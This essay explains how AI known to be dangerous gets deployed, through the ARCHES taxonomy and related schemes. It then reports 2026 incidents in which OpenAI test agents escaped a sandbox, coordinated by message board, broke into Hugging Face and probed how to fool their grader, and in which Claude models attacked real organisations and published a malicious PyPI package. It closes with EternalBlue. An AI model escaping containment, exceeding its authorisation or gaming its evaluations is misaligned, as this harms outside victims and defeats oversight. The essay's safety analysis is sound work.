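# How AI known to be dangerous gets deployed: by loss of control and by choice

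## What makes the deployment of a known danger involuntary or voluntary

AI developers sometimes recognise that a system they have built is dangerous, and it is deployed anyway. This can happen against the developer's will, because somebody steals the system, somebody leaks it by mistake, or the system itself gets past the barriers around it. The developer can also choose to deploy it, perhaps for profit or because a competitor seems about to release something similar. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a report on how AI research bears on human survival, calls the first route involuntary deployment and the second voluntary deployment.

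The deployment of a dangerous product needs explaining, because its maker has reasons to avoid it. Carlsmith (2022) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed up, the likely result would be people not flying, rather than planes crashing every day. An unsafe product often sells badly and exposes its maker to regulators and a ruined reputation, and a bad enough hazard can reach the maker's own family. An AI too unruly to be useful will mostly stay in the laboratory, so Carlsmith concludes that the systems to worry about are the ones that behave well enough to be worth using, or appear to.

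### What counts as deployment

Deployment, as used here, begins when an AI system starts to act on the world outside its test environment, whether or not anyone released it. This is broader than the usual business sense of a launch, because a system can do harm without one. Carlsmith defines deployment as the point where a system leaves development and testing and gains real-world influence, including influence through people who follow its instructions. He admits that there is often no single point. For example, OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 first to a small group of users and then to a wider one, through an interface that the company still controlled. Carlsmith calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence although nobody chose to release it.

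A dangerous model often gets out as a file containing its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after a release of weights as irreversible, and the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove. A model can also act on the outside world without its weights getting out, for instance if it gains access to the internet while running on the company's own servers. This is also deployment, but it is easier to reverse because the company can switch off those servers.

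A danger is known if the people responsible recognised a serious hazard, or strongly suspected one, before deployment. Suspicion has to count because requiring certainty would leave almost no cases to study. In Critch and Krueger's example of a team that loses control of its invention, well-meaning developers suspect that their system is dangerous and are running experiments to learn more.

### Prepotent AI and MPAI

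Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, farming and industry included, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if every member suddenly agreed that it should stop. A prepotent system need not be cleverer than people at everything. It might qualify by outdoing the world's scientists and engineers combined, by copying itself and consuming resources faster than civilisation could react, or by talking nations into ceding control of what they own. Critch and Krueger note that a virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense, because it only has to get past the immune system.

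Critch and Krueger define misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) as prepotent AI whose deployment humanity would not survive. "Misaligned" ordinarily describes a system that pursues objectives other than the intended ones, but for prepotent systems they use survival as the criterion, which is concrete enough for most people to agree on. They expect a prepotent system to be misaligned in this sense unless its makers put real effort into safety. Machines already work on Mars, but humans need breathable air, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, and most large changes to the planet would eventually spoil one of these.

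An MPAI deployment event, in their usage, is either of two things. MPAI becomes deployed, or a system already in deployment becomes MPAI. Counting a change in a running system as a deployment looks odd, since nobody launches anything that day. Their reason is that the loss of control is what matters, and from that moment on humanity may be in much the same position whichever came first. They apply the same rule to prepotent AI and to "transformative" AI, a wider class of systems that have the enormous impact but that people might still be able to stop. Since all MPAI is prepotent and all prepotent AI is transformative, the three moments can only come in one order:

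*T*(transformative) ≤ *T*(prepotent) ≤ *T*(MPAI)

A system may become transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable all on the day somebody switches it on. Or it may run for a long time as merely transformative, become prepotent when it gains a new ability, and become unsurvivable (an MPAI) later still. Until it is prepotent, people may be able to undo what it has done. Once it is prepotent but not yet an MPAI, they might still channel its effects. After that, they can no longer prevent extinction. A safety review that looks only at the day of release would miss any system that became prepotent or unsurvivable later.

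### The decision tree

Critch and Krueger sort MPAI deployment events by what the developers knew and wanted. They assign each event to one of five types by asking four questions in order and stopping at the first "yes."

| Question, in order | Result |
|---|---|
| Was there no single team primarily responsible for developing the MPAI? | Yes: Type 1a, uncoordinated MPAI development |
| Did the team fail to recognise beforehand that the system was or would become prepotent? | Yes: Type 1b, unrecognized prepotence |
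| Did the team fail to recognise beforehand that it was or would become misaligned? | Yes: Type 1c, unrecognized misalignment |
| Did the deployment happen without the team's voluntary permission? | Yes: Type 1d, involuntary MPAI deployment. No: Type 1e, voluntary MPAI deployment |

Their example of uncoordinated development (Type 1a) has two groups. Group A runs a powerful system that lacks one key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm, and the system learns of it and gains the missing ability. Some people in both groups may have foreseen this and continued because their local incentives favored it. So people can know of the danger in a Type 1a event, but that knowledge doesn't belong to a single team that built the system and could have withheld it.

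With unrecognized prepotence (Type 1b), the developers misjudge how much the system can do. They may never have checked, or the system may have behaved in ways that hid its abilities. Critch and Krueger stress that the system need not intend to hide them. If developers keep discarding systems that look dangerous, the ones that remain may be those whose dangerous abilities do not show. With unrecognized misalignment (Type 1c), the developers may well realise that the system is prepotent and hope to use it for some great and permanent good, but they overestimate how well its behaviour fits human interests.

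Only involuntary deployment (Type 1d) and voluntary deployment (Type 1e) presuppose that the developers recognised both the system's prepotence and its misalignment, because a case is assigned to these types only if the answer is "no" to each question about failing to recognise them. An escape therefore counts as Type 1d only if the developers already knew the system was dangerous. If a system escapes from a laboratory where everybody thought it harmless, the case falls under unrecognized prepotence or unrecognized misalignment, even though nobody consented to its deployment.

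### Involuntary deployment

Critch and Krueger divide Type 1d into releases, where existing MPAI gets out, and conversions, where a system already in use becomes MPAI through events that its developers did not intend.

A release can be accidental, as when someone on the development team makes a careless mistake that lets others deploy the technology. Critch and Krueger compare this to the meltdown of a nuclear power plant, for which someone is responsible although no one caused it on purpose. A release can also be unauthorized. Hackers may get the code, or a military or terrorist group may seize it by force, and in both cases those who take it may not know that the system is prepotent or misaligned. An unauthorized release can also happen without outsiders, if a running copy of the system acquires its own deployment as a goal and finds a way to achieve it without permission.

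The tree classifies deployments as voluntary or involuntary from the developers' point of view. If a terrorist group steals MPAI and deliberately switches it on, the tree counts the deployment as involuntary because the team that made the system did not permit it. This is a sensible choice for a report addressed to AI developers, who have more control over their own security than over other people's motives. It does mean that someone may have wanted a deployment that the tree classifies as involuntary.

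Conversions also take two forms. In one, the developers set too few controls on how people and other systems interact with the technology after deployment, and those interactions turn it into MPAI. In the other, the system stays the same but humanity becomes weaker, so people can no longer survive an impact they once could have. A war could cause this by destroying resources and the ability to coordinate.

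Conversions fit awkwardly with the requirement of knowledge. In Type 1d, the developers are supposed to foresee the conversion. If a team foresees that its running system will turn deadly and could shut it down but leaves it on, it has arguably permitted the result, which would make the deployment voluntary. The deployment would be involuntary only if the team had tried to prevent the conversion or had lost the power to. Tests of dangerous systems raise the same difficulty, because the developer chooses to run the test but does not choose the escape.

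### Voluntary deployment and the place of competition

Critch and Krueger give indifference, malice and confusion as motives for voluntary deployment. Indifferent people do not care whether the human species survives, and their pursuit of some other value destroys it as a side effect. Malice motivates a military or terrorist organisation that develops MPAI in the misguided hope of controlling it and using it to threaten enemies. Confused developers would normally never endanger human welfare, but are persuaded to deploy by morally confusing arguments, which might come from malicious people or an AI system.

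Critch and Krueger leave competition off the list and place it among the social conditions that make deployment events more likely. In what they call "unsafe development races", two teams compete for wealth or power, and each takes risks that would be irresponsible from society's point of view. They connect these races mainly with Types 1a, 1b and 1c, since a hurried team diverts resources from safety and overlooks things. Races also make involuntary deployment more likely, because good security is hard to build in a rush. They link races to voluntary deployment in only one scenario, where a competing military or terrorist group deploys in a desperate attempt to overthrow the others by force.

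Critch and Krueger's tree has a place for a company that knows its product is dangerous and releases it because a rival is close behind, but they do not describe such a company. The release would be Type 1e by definition, because the developer permitted it. Yet the company is neither malicious nor indifferent to human survival, and it need not be confused, since deploying may be its best move given what it expects the rival to do. Malice, indifference and confusion are only examples of motives, so the classification still holds, but the omission is a large one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys earlier schemes, including one that gives the AI race its own category, beside malicious use, organizational risks and rogue AI.

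Carlsmith's account is closer to the commercial case. He lists motives that might lead decision-makers to deploy a system, including profit, power, prestige, the thrill of discovery and the wish to solve social problems. Two others are purely competitive, a perceived need to keep up and a desire to stop somebody else from deploying a comparable system first. Some of these benefits remain even when the company knows the system is misaligned, because the system may make money before it does harm and the company may expect to contain any problems. Carlsmith also describes how one actor's extra risk pushes the next to take more, a feedback loop analyzed in detail in formal models of races. But he notes that competition doesn't always erode safety. Drug companies compete hard to be first, yet safety in pharmaceuticals has not collapsed, possibly because regulation, liability and the market have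 raised minimum standards.

Critch returned to the subject three years later with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) covers harm to whole societies, including harm short of extinction, and sorts it by accountability. If no unified group created the technology, the harm is a diffusion of responsibility. If the creators expected no major impact, it is "bigger than expected". If they expected a major impact but no substantial risk, it is "worse than expected". The other three types apply to creators who anticipated harm. If they allowed it as a side effect of pursuing a goal such as profit or influence, the type is willful indifference. If they intended it, the type is state weaponization when they were acting for a government and criminal weaponization when they were not.

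These last three types repeat the voluntary route, but indifference now describes something more familiar. In 2020 it meant people unconcerned with the survival of the species, whereas the 2023 illustration is a technology company whose automated testing learns to cause problems that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain and an outside audit finds nothing conclusive, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. The story, in which nobody wishes anyone ill, is much closer to how a firm under pressure would deploy a known danger.

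Critch and Russell's scheme covers involuntary deployment less well. It includes a lab leak, but under "bigger than expected", the category for creators who foresaw no major impact. It has no suitable category for a careful team that knows its system is dangerous, guards it and loses it to a thief. Strictly applied, its questions would put that team under willful indifference, because the team anticipated a risk and intended no harm, and that seems plainly unfair. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) leaves out consent to deployment. It classifies outcomes by whether anyone intended to kill, and if so whether the intention lay with states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. The 2020 tree remains the most useful of the three for explaining how a recognised danger gets out.

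### What a developer can know

"Known to be dangerous" can refer to a capability, misalignment or a probability of disaster, and a developer may know about one of these but very little about the others.

Capability is the easiest to establish, because a developer can set a model to break into computers in a closed environment and count how often it succeeds. This test doesn't measure whether the model would break into computers nobody had asked it to touch, which is a matter of alignment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI first understood the event primarily as a security issue, and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

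Knowing that an AI system is misaligned is not enough to predict what will happen when it is deployed. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish alignment from control in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They argue that a perfectly aligned system will stay controllable, but that developers might also keep control of an unaligned one if their safety measures are good enough. A company can therefore admit that its model is misaligned and still consistently claim that deployment is safe, though whether anyone should believe the claim depends on its safety measures.

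The probability of a disaster is the hardest thing to establish. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three members of the team separately rated whether each study's test measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. On this evidence they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a phrase they explicitly say grades the evidence and is not a probability. The studies cover systems only up to mid-2025, so the judgment is already dated. A more lasting problem is that strong evidence about real-world behaviour may be impossible to gather responsibly for the most dangerous properties, so a developer who waits for proof before calling a system dangerous may not get it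 until there is an accident.

In the decision tree, a team either recognises or fails to recognise that a system is prepotent, which is a matter of capability, and that it is misaligned. The tree doesn't cover a team that puts the chance of catastrophe at five per cent. Carlsmith's account does, because it separates what decision-makers believe about a system's alignment from how they weigh the harms and benefits of each outcome. Two executives who agree on five per cent may still decide differently if one counts harm to outsiders and the other counts mainly the company's losses. Even if they are equally conscientious, they may disagree because one trusts the test results and the other suspects that the model behaves well only under test. From outside, the decision to deploy looks the same in all these cases.

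No AI deployed so far is MPAI. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that AI was then too limited, in what it could do and where people used it, to threaten human existence. Systems have since become enormously more capable, but humanity could recover from the incidents on record. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt, and used the result to define three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction, and includes MPAI. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a deviation.

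Real cases can therefore show how containment fails, who inside an organisation hears about it, and what managers weigh when a rival is close. Cases from outside AI, such as a stolen hacking tool or an airliner with a known fault, can show the same things, and the harm is over and well documented. But all these cases are weak evidence about how people would behave if they believed there was no second chance, because a company that can patch its product and apologise probably takes more risks than one that can't.

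### A test that goes ahead after containment has failed

The events before the break-in at Hugging Face are a good borderline case, because OpenAI chose to run the tests but did not choose what the agents did. In late May 2026 an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents moving through the network, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal software server. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

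If we ignore that the models were nowhere near prepotent, a strict reading of the decision tree puts this case under unrecognized misalignment, because OpenAI diagnosed the misalignment only later. But the staff did know of a serious hazard, because they were running capable hacking agents in an enclosure that had already leaked. If that counts as a known danger, whether the deployment was voluntary depends on whether anyone permitted it. Nobody gave the agents permission to go online. The people who restarted the tests had just repaired the faults they knew about, and the agents then got out through one that nobody had known of, so the deployment was involuntary. It resembles the escape of a running system in Critch and Krueger's Type 1d, except that the agents sought internet access only as a means of finding solutions to their test.

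The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse, because the staff on call could see agents misusing the network and let them continue. It still did not amount to permission, because knowledge inside the company was scattered. One team had seen the unauthorised internet access in May, but even in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. Both the decision tree and Carlsmith's analysis treat the developer as a single mind that either knows or does not. In a large company, it is better to ask what the people with the power to stop the test believed. The escape was involuntary, however careless, if they thought the repairs would hold, but they permitted it if they expected another escape and ran the test anyway.

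*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox again in September 2026, after security upgrades that proved insufficient, and that the company paused training for the second time. After these repeated escapes, a developer that ran the same kind of test behind the same kind of barrier would have trouble calling the next escape involuntary.

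## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face, 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must write a working attack that uses the flaw. To prove success, the agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that it should only be able to get by breaking in. OpenAI runs tests like this before it releases a model, to learn how well the model can hack and what safeguards it will need.

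OpenAI switched off many of its usual safeguards for the test. It turned off the classifiers, programs that look for and block dangerous hacking in its public products, because a test with them on would partly measure the classifiers. The agents also ran without the standard instructions to stay within bounds and without the second model that checks risky actions in OpenAI's coding product. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could make its models over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Without these safeguards, safety depended mostly on the sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet.

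About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and some of the agents had enough computing budget to run for days. The difficulty of the test gave them a reason to misuse these abilities and resources. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some tasks are impossible because the flaw in question can't be exploited. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

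### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required online files the agent couldn't reach. It tried to get online by breaking into an internal server that supplied software packages, but failed. Four days later, an agent missing a different file left a note on that server asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

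By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. That day, agents in other research work found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed publicly, and misused them to create a repository and run a relay program on the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the break-in six weeks later.

In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package server. An alarm went off the next day, but on-call staff decided it was no reason to stop the test. The agents generated so much traffic that the server went down late on 4 July. The people restoring it found the intrusion, which led OpenAI to intervene.

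OpenAI then rebuilt the server. The repairs it lists for 5 and 6 July all concern the server and who could use it, but the research model had been in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that agents had earned rewards for solutions they got by probing systems outside their tasks, and that this probing had increased over one of the training runs behind the model. So the agents on the rebuilt server had practice at getting around the old one. They were online again just after midnight on 8 July, within a day of the restart, and had a new message board that afternoon.

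By then OpenAI had proof that its agents could take over an internal server, and some employees had seen agents go online without permission. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an employee as saying that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while." Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. That seems right, although the company knew less than the dates alone suggest, because its incident response leaders did not yet realise that the message board existed.

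### The break-in

The agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package server. The best account of what they did next comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works).

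OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 of them used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible and was asking for ideas. Within a few hours, over 50 agents were posting. Some became coordinators who handed out assignments, and the agents developed conventions for claiming jobs and vetoing each other's plans.

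On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential files, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and helped. By the afternoon the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access across several groups of servers. About 700 agents took part in all.

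OpenAI's count of the damage is long:

- The agents ran commands on 41 of the production servers that process datasets.
- They downloaded four private code repositories and read parts of some private datasets.
- They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and internal messaging.
- They used four accounts on four other services, one as a relay and another to store data.

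The outside systems the agents misused included an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. The agents used it as a base for the attack. They also altered a private code repository at Hugging Face, but the change never reached the live product. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

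### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, logged more than 17,000 events and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that the attacker was a system of autonomous agents, but did not know whose they were. When its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

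The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents that were by then breaking further into OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them while responding to the break-in at Hugging Face (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

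OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, 12 days after they got online and a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. It stopped the test that day and disclosed the break-in the next day. State reporting laws did not require the disclosure, because they cover only far deadlier or costlier incidents. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was accurate but flattering, because the team's alert concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only after talking with Hugging Face.

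The activity went unnoticed for so long partly because OpenAI watched its tests less closely than its employees' everyday use of AI. Booth's source inside the company said that OpenAI carefully monitors agents on Codex, its coding platform, but runs evaluations on a separate system that it doesn't monitor by default. OpenAI similarly said in its technical report, published on 26 August, that it already had automated monitors that read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but had concentrated them on internal coding.

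This has some logic, since coding agents work on real software while test agents are supposed to attack imaginary targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a test containing only fictional scenarios may look low-risk. But the models with the fewest restrictions were supervised the least. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluations of its frontier models. It calculates that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

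### What the agents were after

OpenAI said in July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, and that all the evidence pointed to "a rather narrow testing goal." Nothing suggested that they were trying to escape from OpenAI. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's postmortem similarly told Fortune (2026) that the intruder "wasn't trying to break things."

Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to pass the test, but think most of them broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be graded and how to fool the grader, rather than to find the answers. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had got their answers, so they didn't submit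 them. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to learn about the grader and how to fool it, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the grader the agents expected. It never checked how an agent had obtained a flag, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores without leaving the sandbox.

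The agents did some things that pursuing a higher score doesn't explain. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success, because the results would help the others. One agreed to do so after reasoning that it already had almost no chance of succeeding. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which may be why they treated requests from strangers on a message board somewhat like instructions, but checking this was outside the investigators' remit.

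The agents generally knew they had no permission. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Ethical objections seldom changed what the agents did. In one exception, an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and another vetoed the email as social engineering, while hundreds of other agents were attacking the company that hosted the data. At least one agent refused to take part. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

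The agents also faked tool results in around 7% of the transcripts, in small trials of a method for tricking the automated grader. But the investigators found very little reasoning about how to hide from people.

These findings need some caution. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they admit that they could not rule out that it was deliberately deceiving them. The percentages are less certain than the broad picture, which is fairly secure because OpenAI's separate review also found that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

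### Anthropic searches its own records

After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations. It stopped all such tests on the day the review began. In August it found a fourth incident, which the first review had missed, and widened the review to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. Anthropic found no further case as serious as the four.

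A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, left the test machines connected to the internet, so the Claude models did not have to break out. Claude had been told that the machines were offline. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 real addresses and broke into one organisation, then stopped when it identified the target as real. In the fourth case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

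In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and it first tried to get a phone number so that it could sign up for one. It looked for money to pay for the number, but eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

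In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test environments, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation and appeared to believe it. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript, altering the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic has now revised its explanation and identifies two kinds of misalignment: "biased reasoning", in which the model explains away unwelcome evidence, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

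That reversal is a good reason to doubt any company's first account of its own incident, including OpenAI's account of its models' aims. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four cases, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic published its own assessment before METR had reported. The victims could not have checked Anthropic's account, since neither of the two organisations it managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion.

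### Loss of control or a badly sealed test

Booth reports that observers consider the Hugging Face break-in the first real-world loss of control over an AI system. The argument for this is that nobody told the agents to leave the test. They found a hole in the barrier that no human knew about, organised themselves by the hundred, and carried on even though many of them recognised that they had no authority to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked what we should expect of much more powerful models if a developer can't contain one at this level. Booth's source at OpenAI said that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do.

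Other observers think the containment was poor. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. She used to audit nuclear plant systems, which often have no physical connection to the internet. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. On this view, OpenAI ran a dangerous system with weak containment, ignored the alarm and restarted too soon, which would be negligence in any industry.

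The second account fits July 2026 better. The flaw that let the agents out was new, but they had been going through the same server since May. OpenAI could have removed that server from the test, as it later did. It could also have kept the test closed until somebody understood what the agents were writing to one another. The monitor that would have caught them in time was an extension of one that OpenAI already ran elsewhere. None of these measures required a scientific advance. Anthropic likewise believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended.

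This is easy to miss in the public evidence, because outsiders have examined the agents much more closely than they have examined the company. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to address seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the quality of the safeguards and of OpenAI's response. Most of what is known about those comes from OpenAI, which has been fairly candid but is not a neutral source.

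Even if the break-in was due to negligence, it was a loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, which includes small and containable deviations. The deployment was also involuntary either way, since Critch and Krueger put careless accidents and systems that release themselves in the same category. The dispute over negligence does matter to whether the danger was known. OpenAI restarted its test two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. Anthropic knew that the models could hack but did not know that its test machines were online, so its cases are accidents involving a hazard it had failed to recognise.

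The two accounts lead to different precautions. If poor containment is to blame, developers should physically disconnect dangerous tests, monitor them at least as closely as their products, and stop by default when an alarm goes off. OpenAI has adopted a version of the last rule, under which staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. These measures are fairly cheap, and other industries have used similar ones for decades.

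They are much less help once a model is in ordinary use, because people want agents that can go online and work with real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an August case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Since there was no barrier to repair, preventing such incidents means changing how the model behaves, for instance by removing training tasks that reward cheating and by testing for recklessness before release. Anthropic has made some progress. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often for a developer to rely on the model's restraint.

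## Stolen and leaked technology: EternalBlue and AI model weights

A model's restraint doesn't matter if people steal the technology and use it themselves. The best-documented example of such a theft is EternalBlue, a non-AI tool for breaking into Windows computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built it around a flaw unknown to Microsoft. Former employees told The Washington Post that the agency had used the tool for more than five years, and one said it was like fishing with dynamite. Some officials worried about what would happen if the tool got out and discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw. They kept the flaw secret because the tool brought in so much intelligence.

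### WannaCry and NotPetya

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download.

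WannaCry appeared 28 days later, on 12 May. It was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. EternalBlue let it spread between computers by itself. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It stopped spreading that evening, after a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in its code. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

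British hospitals were among the worst-hit victims, although the attack wasn't aimed at them. Tripwire's *WannaCry affected 34% of NHS trusts in England, investigation finds* reports that the attack disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts and infected 603 other health service organisations, including 595 general practices. The National Audit Office reported an estimate of more than 19,000 cancelled appointments, and in five areas some emergency patients had to travel further for treatment. Researchers at Imperial College London later found no rise in deaths at the infected hospitals. The health department could not calculate the cost at first, but in 2018 it estimated £92 million, mostly for restoring computer systems. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion.

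NotPetya followed on 27 June and did more damage. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not get their files back by paying. The attack began in Ukraine and spread to multinational companies with offices there. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired that the government had estimated the total damage at $10 billion. The United States and its allies blamed the Russian military.

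The NSA had used EternalBlue against its own targets for years, so it knew how well the tool worked and how dangerous it was. But it never agreed to let anyone else have it, and the wider deployment was therefore involuntary.

### Why the patch did not prevent the harm

Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and 105 days when NotPetya did. But the National Audit Office found that every infected health service organisation was running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. The health service's IT body had sent alerts about the patch in March and April, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether hospitals acted on them.

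Some hospitals could do little to patch their systems. Hospital equipment such as scanners often runs on old software that only the supplier can update, and Microsoft released no free public patch for unsupported systems such as Windows XP until WannaCry was already spreading. NotPetya could also spread within a company without EternalBlue, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network.

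The NSA could have given everyone more time by telling Microsoft earlier. It is hard to know how much this would have helped hospitals that ignored two alerts, though some would have routinely replaced or updated their computers over five years. Hospital managers and the health department share the blame with the NSA for the damage in Britain, but of the three, only the NSA knew about the flaw before 2017.

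### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

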